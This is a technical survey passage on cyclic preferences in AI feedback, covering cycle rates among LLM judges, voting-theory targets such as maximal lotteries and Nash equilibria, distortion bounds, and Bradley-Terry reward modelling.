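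### Splitting comparisons into scores and a circular part

Counting triples treats a 51% win like a 99% win. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, developed a method, known as HodgeRank, that uses the sizes of the wins. It looks for scores s whose differences match the comparisons as closely as possible, by minimising

Σ w(a, b) · [s(a) − s(b) − C(a, b)]²

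over all pairs, where w(a, b) is the number of judges who compared a with b. Whatever the scores can't explain is the circular part. Jiang and colleagues treat its size as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking, because a large remainder means that no set of scores describes the data well.

When judges have compared every pair equally often, the best score for an answer is simply the average of its row in the comparison table, including the 0 against itself. In the ten-judge example, A gets (0 + 0.6 − 0.2)/3 = 0.133, B gets −0.133 and C gets 0. The split is then:

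| Comparison | Measured | Explained by scores | Circular part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.6 | 0.267 | 0.333 |
| B over C | 0.2 | −0.133 | 0.333 |
| C over A | 0.2 | −0.133 | 0.333 |

The squares of the measured values add up to 0.44, and those of the circular part add up to 0.333, so about 76% of the squared total is circular. For the dice, the share is 100%, because all three scores are 0. But the dice's circular part is only 1/9 on each pair, a third as large as the judges'. The share alone would make the dice look like the bigger problem, so the size is worth reporting too.

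The circular share should also be compared with the share that random errors would produce. If the comparisons were only independent errors of equal variance, the expected circular share would be (n − 2)/n, which is 33% for three answers and 75% for eight. It rises because scores can fit less of the error as the number of pairs grows. If the judge always answers 1 or −1, even a perfect ranking gives a circular share above zero. For example, when A over B, B over C and A over C all equal 1, no scores fit exactly, because the gap from A to C should be the sum of the other two. The circular share is then 11%, and it approaches a third for long rankings.

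Part of this circularity comes from the scale. Under the Bradley-Terry model, score differences match the log-odds, log[P/(1 − P)], not C, so splitting the log-odds leaves no circular part when the model holds. The ten judges' comparisons are still 71.5% circular on the log-odds scale, so their cycle isn't an artefact of how C measures a win.

Jiang and colleagues split the remainder again, into circles among three options and longer circles that contain no complete triple. The longer circles can occur only when some comparisons are missing. If most of the inconsistency is among triples, they suggest trusting the ranking for options that are far apart but not for neighbours. For example, gourmets' comparisons may form a circle among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and another among caviar, foie gras and truffles, even though nearly all gourmets prefer the second group to the first. The calculation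 is an ordinary least-squares regression, whereas finding the ranking that contradicts the fewest comparisons quickly becomes impractical as the number of options grows.

### Cycle rates in AI judges

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested two LLM judges on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions with answers from many chatbots. For each instruction, each judge compared three chatbots' answers in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the win probabilities from the two orders. They counted violations of transitivity with and without a tie band, which treats any average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie.

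| Chatbots compared | GPT-4-Turbo, tie band | GPT-4-Turbo, no band | GPT-3.5-Turbo, tie band | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| One far ahead of two close ones | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Two close ones far ahead of one | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| All close | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo looks very inconsistent when the tie band is used and almost perfectly consistent without it. On more than 96% of the instructions, at least one of its verdicts changed when the answers swapped places, so averaging the two orders pushed many results close to 0.5. Xu and colleagues suspect that other fixed biases, such as a preference for long answers, then decided the rest. A low cycle rate therefore doesn't prove good judgement, since a judge that always picks the longer answer never produces a cycle.

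GPT-4-Turbo's cycles also came mostly from unstable verdicts. For the three closest chatbots, it produced 23 cycles without the tie band. In 22 of them, at least one verdict depended on the order of the answers. The remaining one was the only cycle among the 217 instructions on which all three verdicts were stable. Xu and colleagues conclude correctly that position bias isn't the only cause, but few of these cycles could reflect a stable circular preference. Asking the judge to reason before answering made its verdicts less dependent on order, but the number of cycles rose to 47.

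Xu and colleagues found no cycles among 20 chatbots when they averaged over all the instructions, but the ranking depended heavily on the baseline. AlpacaEval ranks chatbots by how often they beat one fixed opponent, the baseline, and the researchers tried each of the 20 as that opponent. Only 20% of the chatbots kept the same position in every ranking. Rankings can change in this way without cycles because a single score for each chatbot doesn't fully explain the win rates. GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, so their scores would be equal and they should beat Claude 3 Opus equally often, but GPT-4o won 68% of the time and GPT-4-Turbo won 72%. Having every chatbot play every other and fitting Bradley-Terry scores to the results removed the need for a baseline. It also raised the rank correlation with human votes from 95.0% to 96.4%, after a correction for answer length.

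Newer judges show the same dependence on ties. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six models compare school texts by readability and student essays by quality. The rate of strict cycles was 0.0% for every model on both sets. In nearly all the violations, a judge tied A with B and B with C but did not tie A with C. These violations affected between about 4% and 29% of triples, and their rate was a poor predictor of how well a judge ranked the texts. Gemma-3-4B had the highest rate on the readability texts, 27.2%, but its ranking correlated with the human one almost as strongly as GPT-5.4-nano's did (0.676 and 0.691). A judge's consistency on pairs that people had placed far apart predicted its ranking accuracy better.

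A low average rate of cycles can hide documents on which a judge is very inconsistent. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. Depending on the judge, between 33% and 50% of the documents had at least one cycle. For one document, Mistral Small produced cycles in 30.4% of the triples, which is more than coin flips would produce on average. Reversing a minimal set of comparisons to remove the cycles did little to improve the overall rankings, so the study recommends using cycle counts to find the documents on which a judge is unreliable.

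In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) tested judges on long answers to questions and found violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4-Scout and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5-flash. The 25% yardstick probably doesn't apply, because they call a triple "not testable" if the first two comparisons don't form a chain such as A over B and B over C. If they left those triples out of the total, coin flips would give a rate of 50%, because the last comparison alone would decide whether a triple is a violation. If the triples were also in random order, violations would make up only about 2%, 4% and 6% of all triples for the three judges. They don't report how many triples they tested.

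Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a much higher figure in *ELSPR*, 67.96% for Qwen2.5-Max, but it measures something else. They compared seven answers to each question, recorded a tie whenever the verdict changed with the order of the answers, and counted the share of answers in a circular group, meaning one in which a path of wins and ties leads from any answer to any other. A single tie can put all seven answers in such a group. Suppose the judge ranks seven answers perfectly, except that it ties the best with the worst. A path can then run from the best answer down to the worst and return through the tie, so the measure is 100%, even though only 5 of the 35 triples are inconsistent and none is a strict cycle.

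Yu and colleagues also removed the comparisons that conflicted with a reconstructed ranking, about 20% of the data, before training a smaller judge. The share of answers in circular groups fell from 64.28% to 50.50%, but the judge's agreement with people rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%.

### Noise or several consistent orders?

If cycles in AI judges' comparisons were only noise, a single set of scores would still describe the judges' preferences. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this with seven open-weight models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. Each model compared every pair of 50 items in both orders, with four wordings and repeated samples. There were four tasks: judging which joke is funnier, which city has more people, which isotope has the longer half-life, and whom a runaway car should hit (a question from the Moral Machine experiment).

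They measured how badly each model failed the strong test of transitivity, and compared the result with simulations of a single set of scores plus noise. In nearly all cases the failures were too large to be explained by noise, even when the wording and order were held fixed. In the car dilemmas, for example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

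Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model in which each choice comes from one of several consistent orders, picked at random. Within order k, the probability of choosing i over j is

α/2 + (1 − α) · σ(θᵢ − θⱼ),

where θ is an item's score in that order, σ is the logistic function and α is the chance that the model picks at random. This usually predicted comparisons it had not seen at least as well as a single order did. The gains were largest for the car dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and cities.

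Several orders needn't mean several value systems. In the city task, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two of its orders and 41st in its main one, which looks like confusion about a fact. Failing the strong test rules out one set of scores with independent noise, but a judge with a single ranking can still fail it if they find some pairs easier to compare than others. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a mixture of orders from errors that are correlated across comparisons.

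The result is compatible with Brocai and Becker's if inconsistency depends on the task. Readability is close to a single quality, so a judge's mistakes are mostly between texts that are about equally readable, while moral choices involve several considerations that can conflict. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) compared language models' choices between descriptions of moral violations with three models of noisy but transitive choice. It also found that the choices often didn't fit any single scale.

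### What is known about people

The evidence suggests that individuals' preferences rarely form genuine cycles, though most of it comes from choices between gambles, treatments or goods. Group preferences can form cycles, and Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Kurrild-Klitgaard that found one in real data. Nobody seems to have measured how often people's preferences between chatbot answers form cycles.

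The large preference datasets are poorly suited to measuring how inconsistent human comparisons are. Jahan and colleagues collected 1.3 million human comparisons, but the violation rates they report are for the AI judges. Their largest source uses the scores of comments on Reddit and Stack Exchange, and counts a comment as preferred if it has a higher score than an earlier one. Comparisons made this way can't form a cycle, whatever people think. Another source, Chatbot Arena, records a vote on only one pair of answers per conversation, but finding a cycle takes at least three answers to the same question.

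Chawla and colleagues' analysis of human answers to the car dilemmas comes closer. Three orders fitted the data, with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%. The order weighted 59% protects children and pregnant women, and the one weighted 26% protects people of high status. This is good evidence of disagreement but not of cycles. If 59% of voters always followed the same order, they would win every majority vote, so the results would be transitive.

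### Do cycles become certain as responses multiply?

Liu and colleagues argue from probability theory that cycles are almost unavoidable. They assume that m people each rank the same n responses from best to worst. In the simplest case, everyone picks a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. If m and n are both at least 3, then

P(at least one majority cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The chance of avoiding a cycle shrinks exponentially as responses are added.

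If three people each rank three responses at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or 5.6%, produce a cycle in the majority preferences. Thirty responses can be split into ten separate groups of three, each with an independent 5.6% chance of a cycle, so the probability of at least one cycle is at least 44%. With 100 responses, it is at least 85%. Both figures are underestimates because they ignore overlapping groups of three.

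The theorem also covers responses of unequal quality. In what Liu and colleagues call the Luce model, each response has a positive weight λ. Each person builds a ranking by repeatedly drawing one of the remaining responses, with probability proportional to its weight. The bound still holds if all the weights lie between two fixed positive limits, but its constants now depend on those limits and on the number of people.

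Under the same conditions, the chance that some response beats every other falls to zero as n grows, roughly in proportion to n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉), where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up. This is 1/√n for three people and 1/n for any even number of people.

Liu and colleagues' assumptions don't support their conclusion that a reward model, which gives each response one score, will almost certainly fail to capture human preferences. In the Luce model, a random person prefers response i to response j with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), where λ is a response's weight. This is the Bradley-Terry model, so a single set of scores fits the whole population's preferences perfectly. When the weights differ, cycles appear only because the majority in a small sample can easily differ from the population's majority. If the set of responses is fixed, these cycles disappear as more people are added. Cycles persist in large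 groups only if weights are equal, in which case the population has no preference between the responses.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. The Luce model is equivalent to each person drawing a separate random score for every response, even when two responses are nearly identical. People who like an answer usually like a paraphrase of it too, so sampling more answers from one chatbot adds fewer independent chances of a cycle than the theorem assumes. Some kinds of disagreement produce no cycles. If answers differ only in length, and each person prefers whichever is closer to her ideal length, an odd number of people can't produce a majority cycle, as the economist Duncan Black showed in 1948.

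Other assumptions make cycles look rarer than they may be. The theorem assumes that everyone has a strict ranking, but real people can be inconsistent. And a population containing groups with different values, like the one in the car dilemmas, doesn't follow a single Luce model, so its cycles could persist however many votes are collected.

Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that the responses contain at least one cycle. The 80 responses in *JEV versus LLMs* contained 639 cyclic triples, less than 1% of all triples. A cycle does more harm to training when it is among the best answers, because then there is no obvious answer to train toward. A cycle among bad answers matters little if one answer beats them all.

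## Choosing what counts as best when comparisons conflict

In the background section's table, eight of the ten judges prefer A to B, six prefer B to C, and six prefer C to A, so no answer beats both of the others. Before training on comparisons like these, a developer needs a rule for turning them into a training target. Voting theorists have proposed several rules, which give different results for this table.

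| Target | What qualifies | Result for the ten judges |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet winner | An option that beats every other option | None |
| Copeland winner | The option that beats the most others | A, B and C tie with one win each |
| Borda winner | The option with the highest average win rate | A with 60%, ahead of C (50%) and B (40%) |
| Minimax equilibrium | A policy that no other policy beats on average | A 20%, B 20% and C 60% of the time |

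When there is a Condorcet winner, it is the strongest candidate for best, because no majority prefers another option to it. The Copeland rule and the equilibrium also select it, but the Borda rule may not. Suppose x beats both y and z 51% of the time, and y beats z 90% of the time. The Condorcet winner is x, but y has the higher average win rate (69.5% against 51%) because it beats z so often.

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrast the equilibrium with what they call a Copeland winner, but their formula can pick the Borda winner instead. They describe a Copeland winner as the option that beats the most others, while the formula adds up C(a, b) over all opponents b. The two agree if every comparison is a certain win or a certain loss. With graded comparisons, which their definition of C allows, the formula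 ranks options by average win rate and so picks the Borda winner. For the ten judges it picks A, while counting wins gives a three-way tie. Their criticism of Copeland winners is therefore mostly a criticism of Borda winners.

The targets can also conflict more sharply than they do here. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, construct a table of five options in which one option beats three of the other four and has the highest average win rate, yet the equilibrium gives it zero probability. The equilibrium gives equal probability to three options that form a cycle, and this mixture narrowly beats the excluded option. Such conflicts seem to be rare. Dudík and colleagues sampled over a million tables from web-search ranking data, and in more than 99.9% of them the equilibrium gave some probability to a Copeland winner.

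### Deriving the equilibrium

Let p_A, p_B and p_C be the probabilities with which a policy gives each answer. Against an opponent that always gives A, the policy ties when it gives A, loses by 0.6 when it gives B and wins by 0.2 when it gives C. An equilibrium must average at least 0 against each of the three answers:

- against A: −0.6 p_B + 0.2 p_C ≥ 0, so p_C ≥ 3p_B
- against B: 0.6 p_A − 0.2 p_C ≥ 0, so 3p_A ≥ p_C
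- against C: −0.2 p_A + 0.2 p_B ≥ 0, so p_B ≥ p_A

Together these give p_C ≥ 3p_B ≥ 3p_A ≥ p_C. The chain starts and ends with the same number, so all its terms must be equal. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the only solution is 20% A, 20% B and 60% C.

Against an opponent that always gives A, the policy's win rate is 0.2 × 50% + 0.2 × 20% + 0.6 × 60%, which is 50%. It is also 50% against an opponent that always gives B or one that always gives C. An opponent that mixes answers gets an average of these results, so it can't do better than 50% either.

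When three answers form a cycle, the equilibrium gives each one a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. C gets the highest probability because A's margin over B is the largest. These probabilities don't reflect how many judges favour each answer, since as many judges rank A first as rank C first, yet the equilibrium chooses C three times as often as A.

### Why there is always an equilibrium

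Write C(p, q) for the average comparison when one answer comes from policy p and the other from policy q. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 covers any such game with finitely many options:

max over p of min over q of C(p, q) = min over q of max over p of C(p, q).

On the left, the first player announces a policy and the opponent replies with the best response to it. On the right, the opponent announces first. The theorem is that the first player gets the same result, v, in either order.

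But the game is symmetric. Since C(p, q) = −C(q, p), announcing first is worth v to either player, so the first player gets v when announcing first and −v when the opponent does. By the theorem, the first player gets the same result either way, so v = −v, and v is 0. Some policy p therefore has C(p, q) ≥ 0 against every q, which makes it an equilibrium by definition.

The theorem applies to chatbots because the number of possible answers up to a given length is finite, though enormous. For a short list of options, linear programming, a standard method, finds the equilibrium exactly and efficiently, as *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) notes. Nobody can list every answer a language model might give, so a developer has to approximate the equilibrium through training.

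### Testing Christiano's argument

In *Optimizing with comparisons*, Christiano defends the equilibrium by claiming that nobody can "robustly" improve on any answer in its support, which is the set of answers it gives with positive probability. That is, if x is in the support and y is any other answer, then C(x, z) > C(y, z) for some plausible answer z, meaning that x does better than y against z. He gives no proof and doesn't define "plausible". If it means "in the support", the claim is almost true.

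Let p be the equilibrium. No answer beats p, so every answer averages 0 or less against it. But p averages exactly 0 against itself, and that figure is a weighted average of the results of the answers in its support, so each of them must get exactly 0. Now compare x, which gets 0 against p, with y, which gets at most 0:

Σ p(z) · [C(x, z) − C(y, z)] ≥ 0.

Either some bracket is positive, which is Christiano's claim, or every bracket is zero.

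When y beats x, the bracket for z = x is negative, so some other answer in the support must make up for it. For the ten judges, C beats A, but A does much better than C against B (0.6 compared with −0.2). Replacing A with C would help in the comparison with A but hurt in the comparison with B.

The claim fails only if every bracket is zero, which means that y ties with x and does equally well against everything else in the support. This is harmless if y is an exact copy of x. It is worse if x and y tie, but x beats w 60% of the time and y beats w 90% of the time. Always giving x is then an equilibrium, although y is never worse and is sometimes better. The second case requires an exact tie, so it should be rare in real data.

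If each judge has a consistent ranking, the claim implies that the equilibrium never gives an answer that every judge considers worse than some available alternative. Suppose every judge prefers y to x. Any judge who prefers x to a third answer z then also prefers y to z, so y does at least as well as x against every answer, and x can't be in the support. The protection against worse answers is weak when the judges aren't unanimous. The ten judges' equilibrium gives B a fifth of the time, although eight of them prefer A to B.

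However, the argument also works for other targets. The Borda winner has the highest total of C(x, z) over all z, so any y must do worse than it against some z or match it everywhere. An answer that beats a Copeland winner can't robustly improve on it either, because it would beat everything the Copeland winner beats as well as the Copeland winner itself, and so have more wins. The equilibrium differs in that z comes from the answers the agent actually gives, whereas with the Borda rule z may be an answer that nobody would ever offer. Christiano's argument is a reason to find the equilibrium acceptable, but it doesn't establish his stronger claim that nothing else could be sensible.

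### Paraphrases and merged groups

Voting theory offers better grounds for choosing the equilibrium, which is known in that field as a maximal lottery. Germain Kreweras proposed a version in 1965 that counts only which option wins each comparison, and Peter Fishburn proposed the version that uses the margins in 1984. Fishburn showed that it always picks the Condorcet winner if there is one, and that it never picks anything outside the Smith set, the smallest group of options whose members all beat everything outside the group.

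Dudík and colleagues emphasise the effect of copies in the list of options, which matters for language models because they can phrase the same answer in many ways. Suppose the ten judges' list contains A, B and four phrasings of C that tie with one another. A's average win rate falls from 60% to 48%, because it now meets C four times. B's rises from 40% to 52%, which moves it from last place to Borda winner. With three phrasings of C, all the options tie at 50%, and picking one at random from the list gives A, B or C with probabilities of 20%, 20% and 60%, which is the equilibrium. The Copeland rule is just as sensitive to copies, since adding one copy of A to the original list gives C two wins and makes it the sole winner. With four phrasings of C, the equilibrium still gives A and B 20% each and divides C's 60% among its phrasings.

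Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, turn this into a proof that the equilibrium is the only rule of its kind. They ask for two properties:

- **Population-consistency.** If two separate groups would both choose the same lottery, the combined group should be able to choose it too.
- **Composition-consistency.** Adding variants of one option shouldn't change the probabilities of the others, and the variants should share their probability as they would if they were the only options.

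To illustrate the second property, suppose a and b would each get 1/2, and b has a variant b′. If b would get 2/3 and b′ 1/3 in a choice between only those two, then a should get 1/2, b 1/3 and b′ 1/6 when all three are available.

No rule that avoids lotteries has both properties. Among rules that allow them, only maximal lotteries has both, given some mild technical conditions. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extends the proof from fractions of a population to finite numbers of voters, and notes that the equilibrium is unique whenever the number of voters is odd. Random dictatorship, which picks a voter at random and follows that voter's first choice, has only the first property.

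Swamy and colleagues point out that population-consistency is valuable to developers who reuse preference data. If the data from two groups of annotators lead to the same target, the pooled data should lead to it too. But this rarely applies exactly, because two groups will seldom have the same mixture as their target unless they agree on a single answer. Composition-consistency is similarly limited because it covers only variants that every person ranks next to each other. Real paraphrases differ in tone and length, and some people will rank other answers between them. The proof also starts from rankings, which don't record how strongly people feel, so it can't justify ignoring that information.

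### Changing the payoffs

The equilibrium depends on how the game scores each comparison. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, asked which scoring systems keep its good properties. They replace each win probability P with Ψ(P), where Ψ is some function, and assume that no two answers tie. If Ψ is continuous at ½, the equilibrium is certain to stay within the Smith set exactly when

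Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(½) for every t, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) for every t below ½.

The first condition makes one side's gain equal to the other's loss. The second makes losing worse than tying. Many functions qualify, and they produce very different mixtures for the ten judges:

| Payoff | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin, 2P − 1 | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Only who wins, 1 or −1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Log-odds, log[P/(1 − P)] | 18% | 18% | 63% |
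| Margin cubed | 3% | 3% | 93% |

Scoring each comparison as 1 or −1 isn't continuous at ½, but Shi and colleagues prove separately that it also stays within the Smith set. Christiano was happy to use this scoring, which turns a policy that mostly gives C into one that gives all three answers equally often. If a developer only wants to avoid answers outside the Smith set, the choice between these rows is arbitrary. The reason to prefer the first row is population-consistency. Brandl and Brandt note, for example, that cubing the margins preserves composition-consistency but breaks population-consistency.

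To meet the first condition, a learned preference model should satisfy P(a beats b) + P(b beats a) = 1, but Shi and colleagues point out that several models in use don't guarantee this. An agent trained on one of them may give answers outside the Smith set. Averaging the model's predictions over both orders of a and b, as in the background section, restores the condition.

### The objection to randomising

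An agent at the equilibrium may give two people different answers to the same question by chance. Brandl and colleagues concede that a lottery would be highly controversial in a presidential election, but they find it more acceptable for a small group that votes repeatedly on where to meet. They think acceptance depends partly on how random the rule is and partly on how often people use it, since luck evens out over many draws.

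Chatbots do well on the first count because they answer many questions and already choose their words partly at random. But someone who asks a single important medical question and gets the answer most people consider worse has no later answers to make up for it.

The equilibrium usually involves little randomness. It mixes answers only when there is no Condorcet winner, and Liu and colleagues prove that it then uses at least three if there are no ties. Two can't be enough, because one of them beats the other, and always giving the better one would beat the mixture. In Dudík and colleagues' search data, the equilibrium nearly always used one or three options and never more than five. Brandl and colleagues cite simulations with up to 30 options in which it used fewer than four on average. They also cite a simulation of 15 voters in which a Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three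 options but only 59% with 50. A chatbot has far more than 50 possible answers, so mixing may be more common for chatbots than in elections.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, see mixing answers as an advantage. They imagine three types of people and three answers. Each type has a preference within only one pair of answers, and together their preferences form a cycle. If one type makes up 32.3% of the population and the others 33.8% each, an agent that maximises a fitted reward always gives the same answer, and a slight change in the population makes it switch entirely to another. The equilibrium gives the three answers 33.8%, 33.8% and 32.3% of the time, and these figures change only slightly when the population changes slightly.

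This steadiness holds only while the cycle lasts. Suppose C's win rate against A, in the ten judges' table, falls gradually from 60% to just above 50%. The equilibrium moves smoothly to about 25% A, almost no B and 75% C. If a few more votes put A just ahead of C, A becomes the Condorcet winner and the equilibrium jumps to 100% A. A small error in measuring a win rate near 50% can therefore change the target substantially.

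Another complaint is that the equilibrium is too defensive. It wins half the time against A, B or C, so it never comes out ahead of any of them. Always giving A would lose to C but would win about 57% of the time against an answer drawn at random from the three. Nobody is choosing rival answers to make a chatbot look bad, so there seems to be little reason to prepare for the worst opponent. But an average requires a list of opponents, and the winner can depend on that list, as in the example with four phrasings of C. Developers have a good case for using the average if they know which alternatives their users are realistically choosing between. Otherwise, the equilibrium is safer.

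### Dependence on which options exist

Adding a third answer can change how the equilibrium treats the first two. Suppose the agent can produce only A and B, and judges prefer A 80% of the time. The equilibrium then always gives A. After the agent learns to produce C, the equilibrium gives A and B 20% of the time each, although the judges still prefer A to B 80% of the time.

Other voting rules have the same kind of problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings into a group ranking can meet all three of these conditions: it respects unanimous preferences, it does not simply follow one person, and its order for any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

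The equilibrium remains an equilibrium if we remove an answer that it never includes, or add one that doesn't beat the current mixture. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* lists this property, agenda consistency, among the strengths of maximal lotteries. But an agent in training keeps discovering new answers. If people's preferences formed a single ranking, each discovery would either become the new best answer or change nothing. When there are cycles, a discovery can also bring back an answer that the agent had rightly stopped giving.

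### Ignoring how much people care

Counting wins ignores the strength of preferences, as the section on collecting comparisons showed, and none of the four targets corrects for this. This objection is more serious than the one about randomising. If x and y are the only answers, 51% of people slightly prefer x, and x badly harms the other 49%, then x is still the Condorcet, Copeland and Borda winner, and the equilibrium is to always give x.

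Asking people how strongly they prefer one answer to another would solve the problem if their replies were accurate and on a common scale. If person i reports the difference in value u_i(a) − u_i(b), the average over everyone is U(a) − U(b), where U is average utility, a measure of how much an answer benefits people. These average differences can't form a cycle, and the equilibrium maximises U. But in practice people don't share a common scale.

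Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, investigate how much average utility a developer can secure from comparisons alone. They assume that each person's utility for an answer lies between 0 and 1, and that a person prefers x to y with probability

σ(β · [u(x) − u(y)]),

where σ is the logistic function and a higher β means that people choose more reliably. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case and with unlimited data. A distortion of 1 is perfect. For the equilibrium it is

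(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is close to β/2 when β is large. If β is 5, people who see the largest possible difference choose correctly 99.3% of the time, and the distortion is 2.53. The equilibrium then secures at least 39% of the best possible average utility.

The proof uses the fact that the equilibrium wins at least half the time against every policy, including the one with the highest average utility. The logistic curve is steepest in the middle, with a slope of β/4, and flattens towards the ends. Gölz and colleagues use this to put a straight-line limit on the win rate of x over y:

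P(x beats y) − ½ ≤ β · [¼ · U(x) − ℓ · U(y)], where ℓ = [σ(β) − ½]/β.

When x is the equilibrium and y is the best policy, the left side is at least 0, so the best policy's utility is at most 1/(4ℓ) times the equilibrium's. This factor equals the distortion above.

No method can do better if each person makes only one comparison. Suppose β is 5 and 20% of people get a utility of 1 from answer a and 0 from every other answer, while the remaining 80% get 0 from a and 0.1 from every other answer. Answer a then has an average utility of 0.20, and each of the others has 0.08. The many people who mildly dislike a almost exactly balance the few who love it, so every comparison comes out close to 50–50 and the data contain no sign that a is better. With several comparisons per person, some methods might detect the minority from patterns in their choices, but the limit still applies to the equilibrium,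 the Borda rule and many other methods.

The Borda rule does worse than the equilibrium. Its distortion is at least about β when β is large, and at most the square of the equilibrium's. The gap widens when a developer limits how far the policy may move from a reference policy, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. The equilibrium's bound stays the same, but the distortion of standard RLHF, which maximises a fitted reward, can grow exponentially with β. In Gölz and colleagues' example, most comparisons involve an answer that the reference policy almost never gives. The reward model fits those comparisons well but ranks the two usable answers in the wrong order.

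These results answer the intensity objection only if people who care less also choose more randomly. In the slight-majority example, suppose that the 51% gain 0.01 from x and the 49% lose 1, with β still at 5. The people who gain hardly notice the difference and choose x only 51% of the time, while those it harms nearly always choose y. So y wins about 73% of the comparisons, and the equilibrium correctly favors y. For the majority to choose x reliably, β would have to be around 500, and the distortion bound would then be about 250, which guarantees very little.

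People can choose consistently even when little is at stake. Most would reliably choose the version of an answer without a spelling mistake, even though the mistake does them almost no harm. They may also be unsure which of two medical treatments is better when the difference is a matter of life and death. More careful judges would also weaken the bound, because they would choose consistently even when they cared very little. If an answer could seriously harm a minority, a separate rule against giving it is safer than relying on noise in the comparisons.

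### What happens to minorities

Developers can reasonably aim for something other than the highest average utility. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other, with equal strength, the equilibrium gives the majority's answer every time. A developer might instead want the agent to give each answer about half the time, which Shi and colleagues call preference matching. Under the Bradley-Terry model, preference matching means giving each answer with a probability proportional to e^r, where r is the answer's score.

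Shi and colleagues prove that changing the payoffs can't fix this under three conditions. The payoff between two different answers must be a smooth function of the ratio of their target probabilities, the payoff for an answer against itself must be constant, and neither may depend on the number of possible answers. No game that meets these conditions has the target mixture as its only equilibrium for every possible target. A solution exists if the payoffs may depend on the number of answers, but for a language model that number is huge and unknown.

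This result seems to count against the equilibrium, while Gölz and colleagues' results favour it, but the two are compatible because they concern different goals. With a 51–49 split, always giving the majority's answer satisfies 51% of people and matching the split satisfies 50.02%, so fairness to the minority lowers satisfaction by less than one percentage point. With an 80–20 split, the figures are 80% and 68%, and matching is harder to justify. Liu and colleagues present the equilibrium's mixing as a way of preserving minority preferences, but it mixes only when there is no Condorcet winner, so it does not preserve the preferences of a 49% minority that faces a consistent majority.

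Showing each user several answers and letting them pick may not help, as Cai and Zheng (2026) prove in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*. If the equilibrium always gives the majority's answer, extra samples are repeats, and the guaranteed win rate can stay barely above 50% however many the user sees. For users who see k answers, Cai and Zheng propose a game with k + 1 players, in which each player tries to beat the combined answers of all the others. Drawing k answers from its equilibrium guarantees that users will like at least one of them as much as any single rival answer with probability k/(k + 1), or 80% for four answers. No method can guarantee more in general. When k is 1, this is the ordinary equilibrium with its 50% guarantee, so the choice of target also depends on how many answers the user will see.

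## Fitting a single score to the comparisons

Most developers give every answer a single score instead of aiming for the equilibrium. They choose the scores that best fit the comparisons, then train the policy to produce high-scoring answers. This turns the problem back into ordinary reinforcement learning, with a learned reward in place of a programmed one.

### From pairs to a trained policy

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure for language models. A model that has already learned to imitate good answers serves as the reference policy. It produces two answers to each question, and a person picks the better one.

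The developer then fits a reward model r. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the scores predict each comparison by

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores predict an even split, a gap of 1 predicts a 73% win rate, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. Fitting means minimising the average of

−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

over the data. Each comparison pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down, in proportion to the probability that the model had given to the wrong result. A result that the model already expected hardly moves the scores.

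Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy π to maximise

E[r(a)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference policy and τ sets the strength of the KL penalty. The reward model learned from answers like those of the reference policy, so its scores are less reliable for very different answers, and the penalty discourages the policy from moving that far. It also stops the policy from giving the same answer every time. The best policy has an exact formula:

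π(a) = π_ref(a) · e^(r(a)/τ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. As τ shrinks, nearly all the probability moves to the answer with the highest score.

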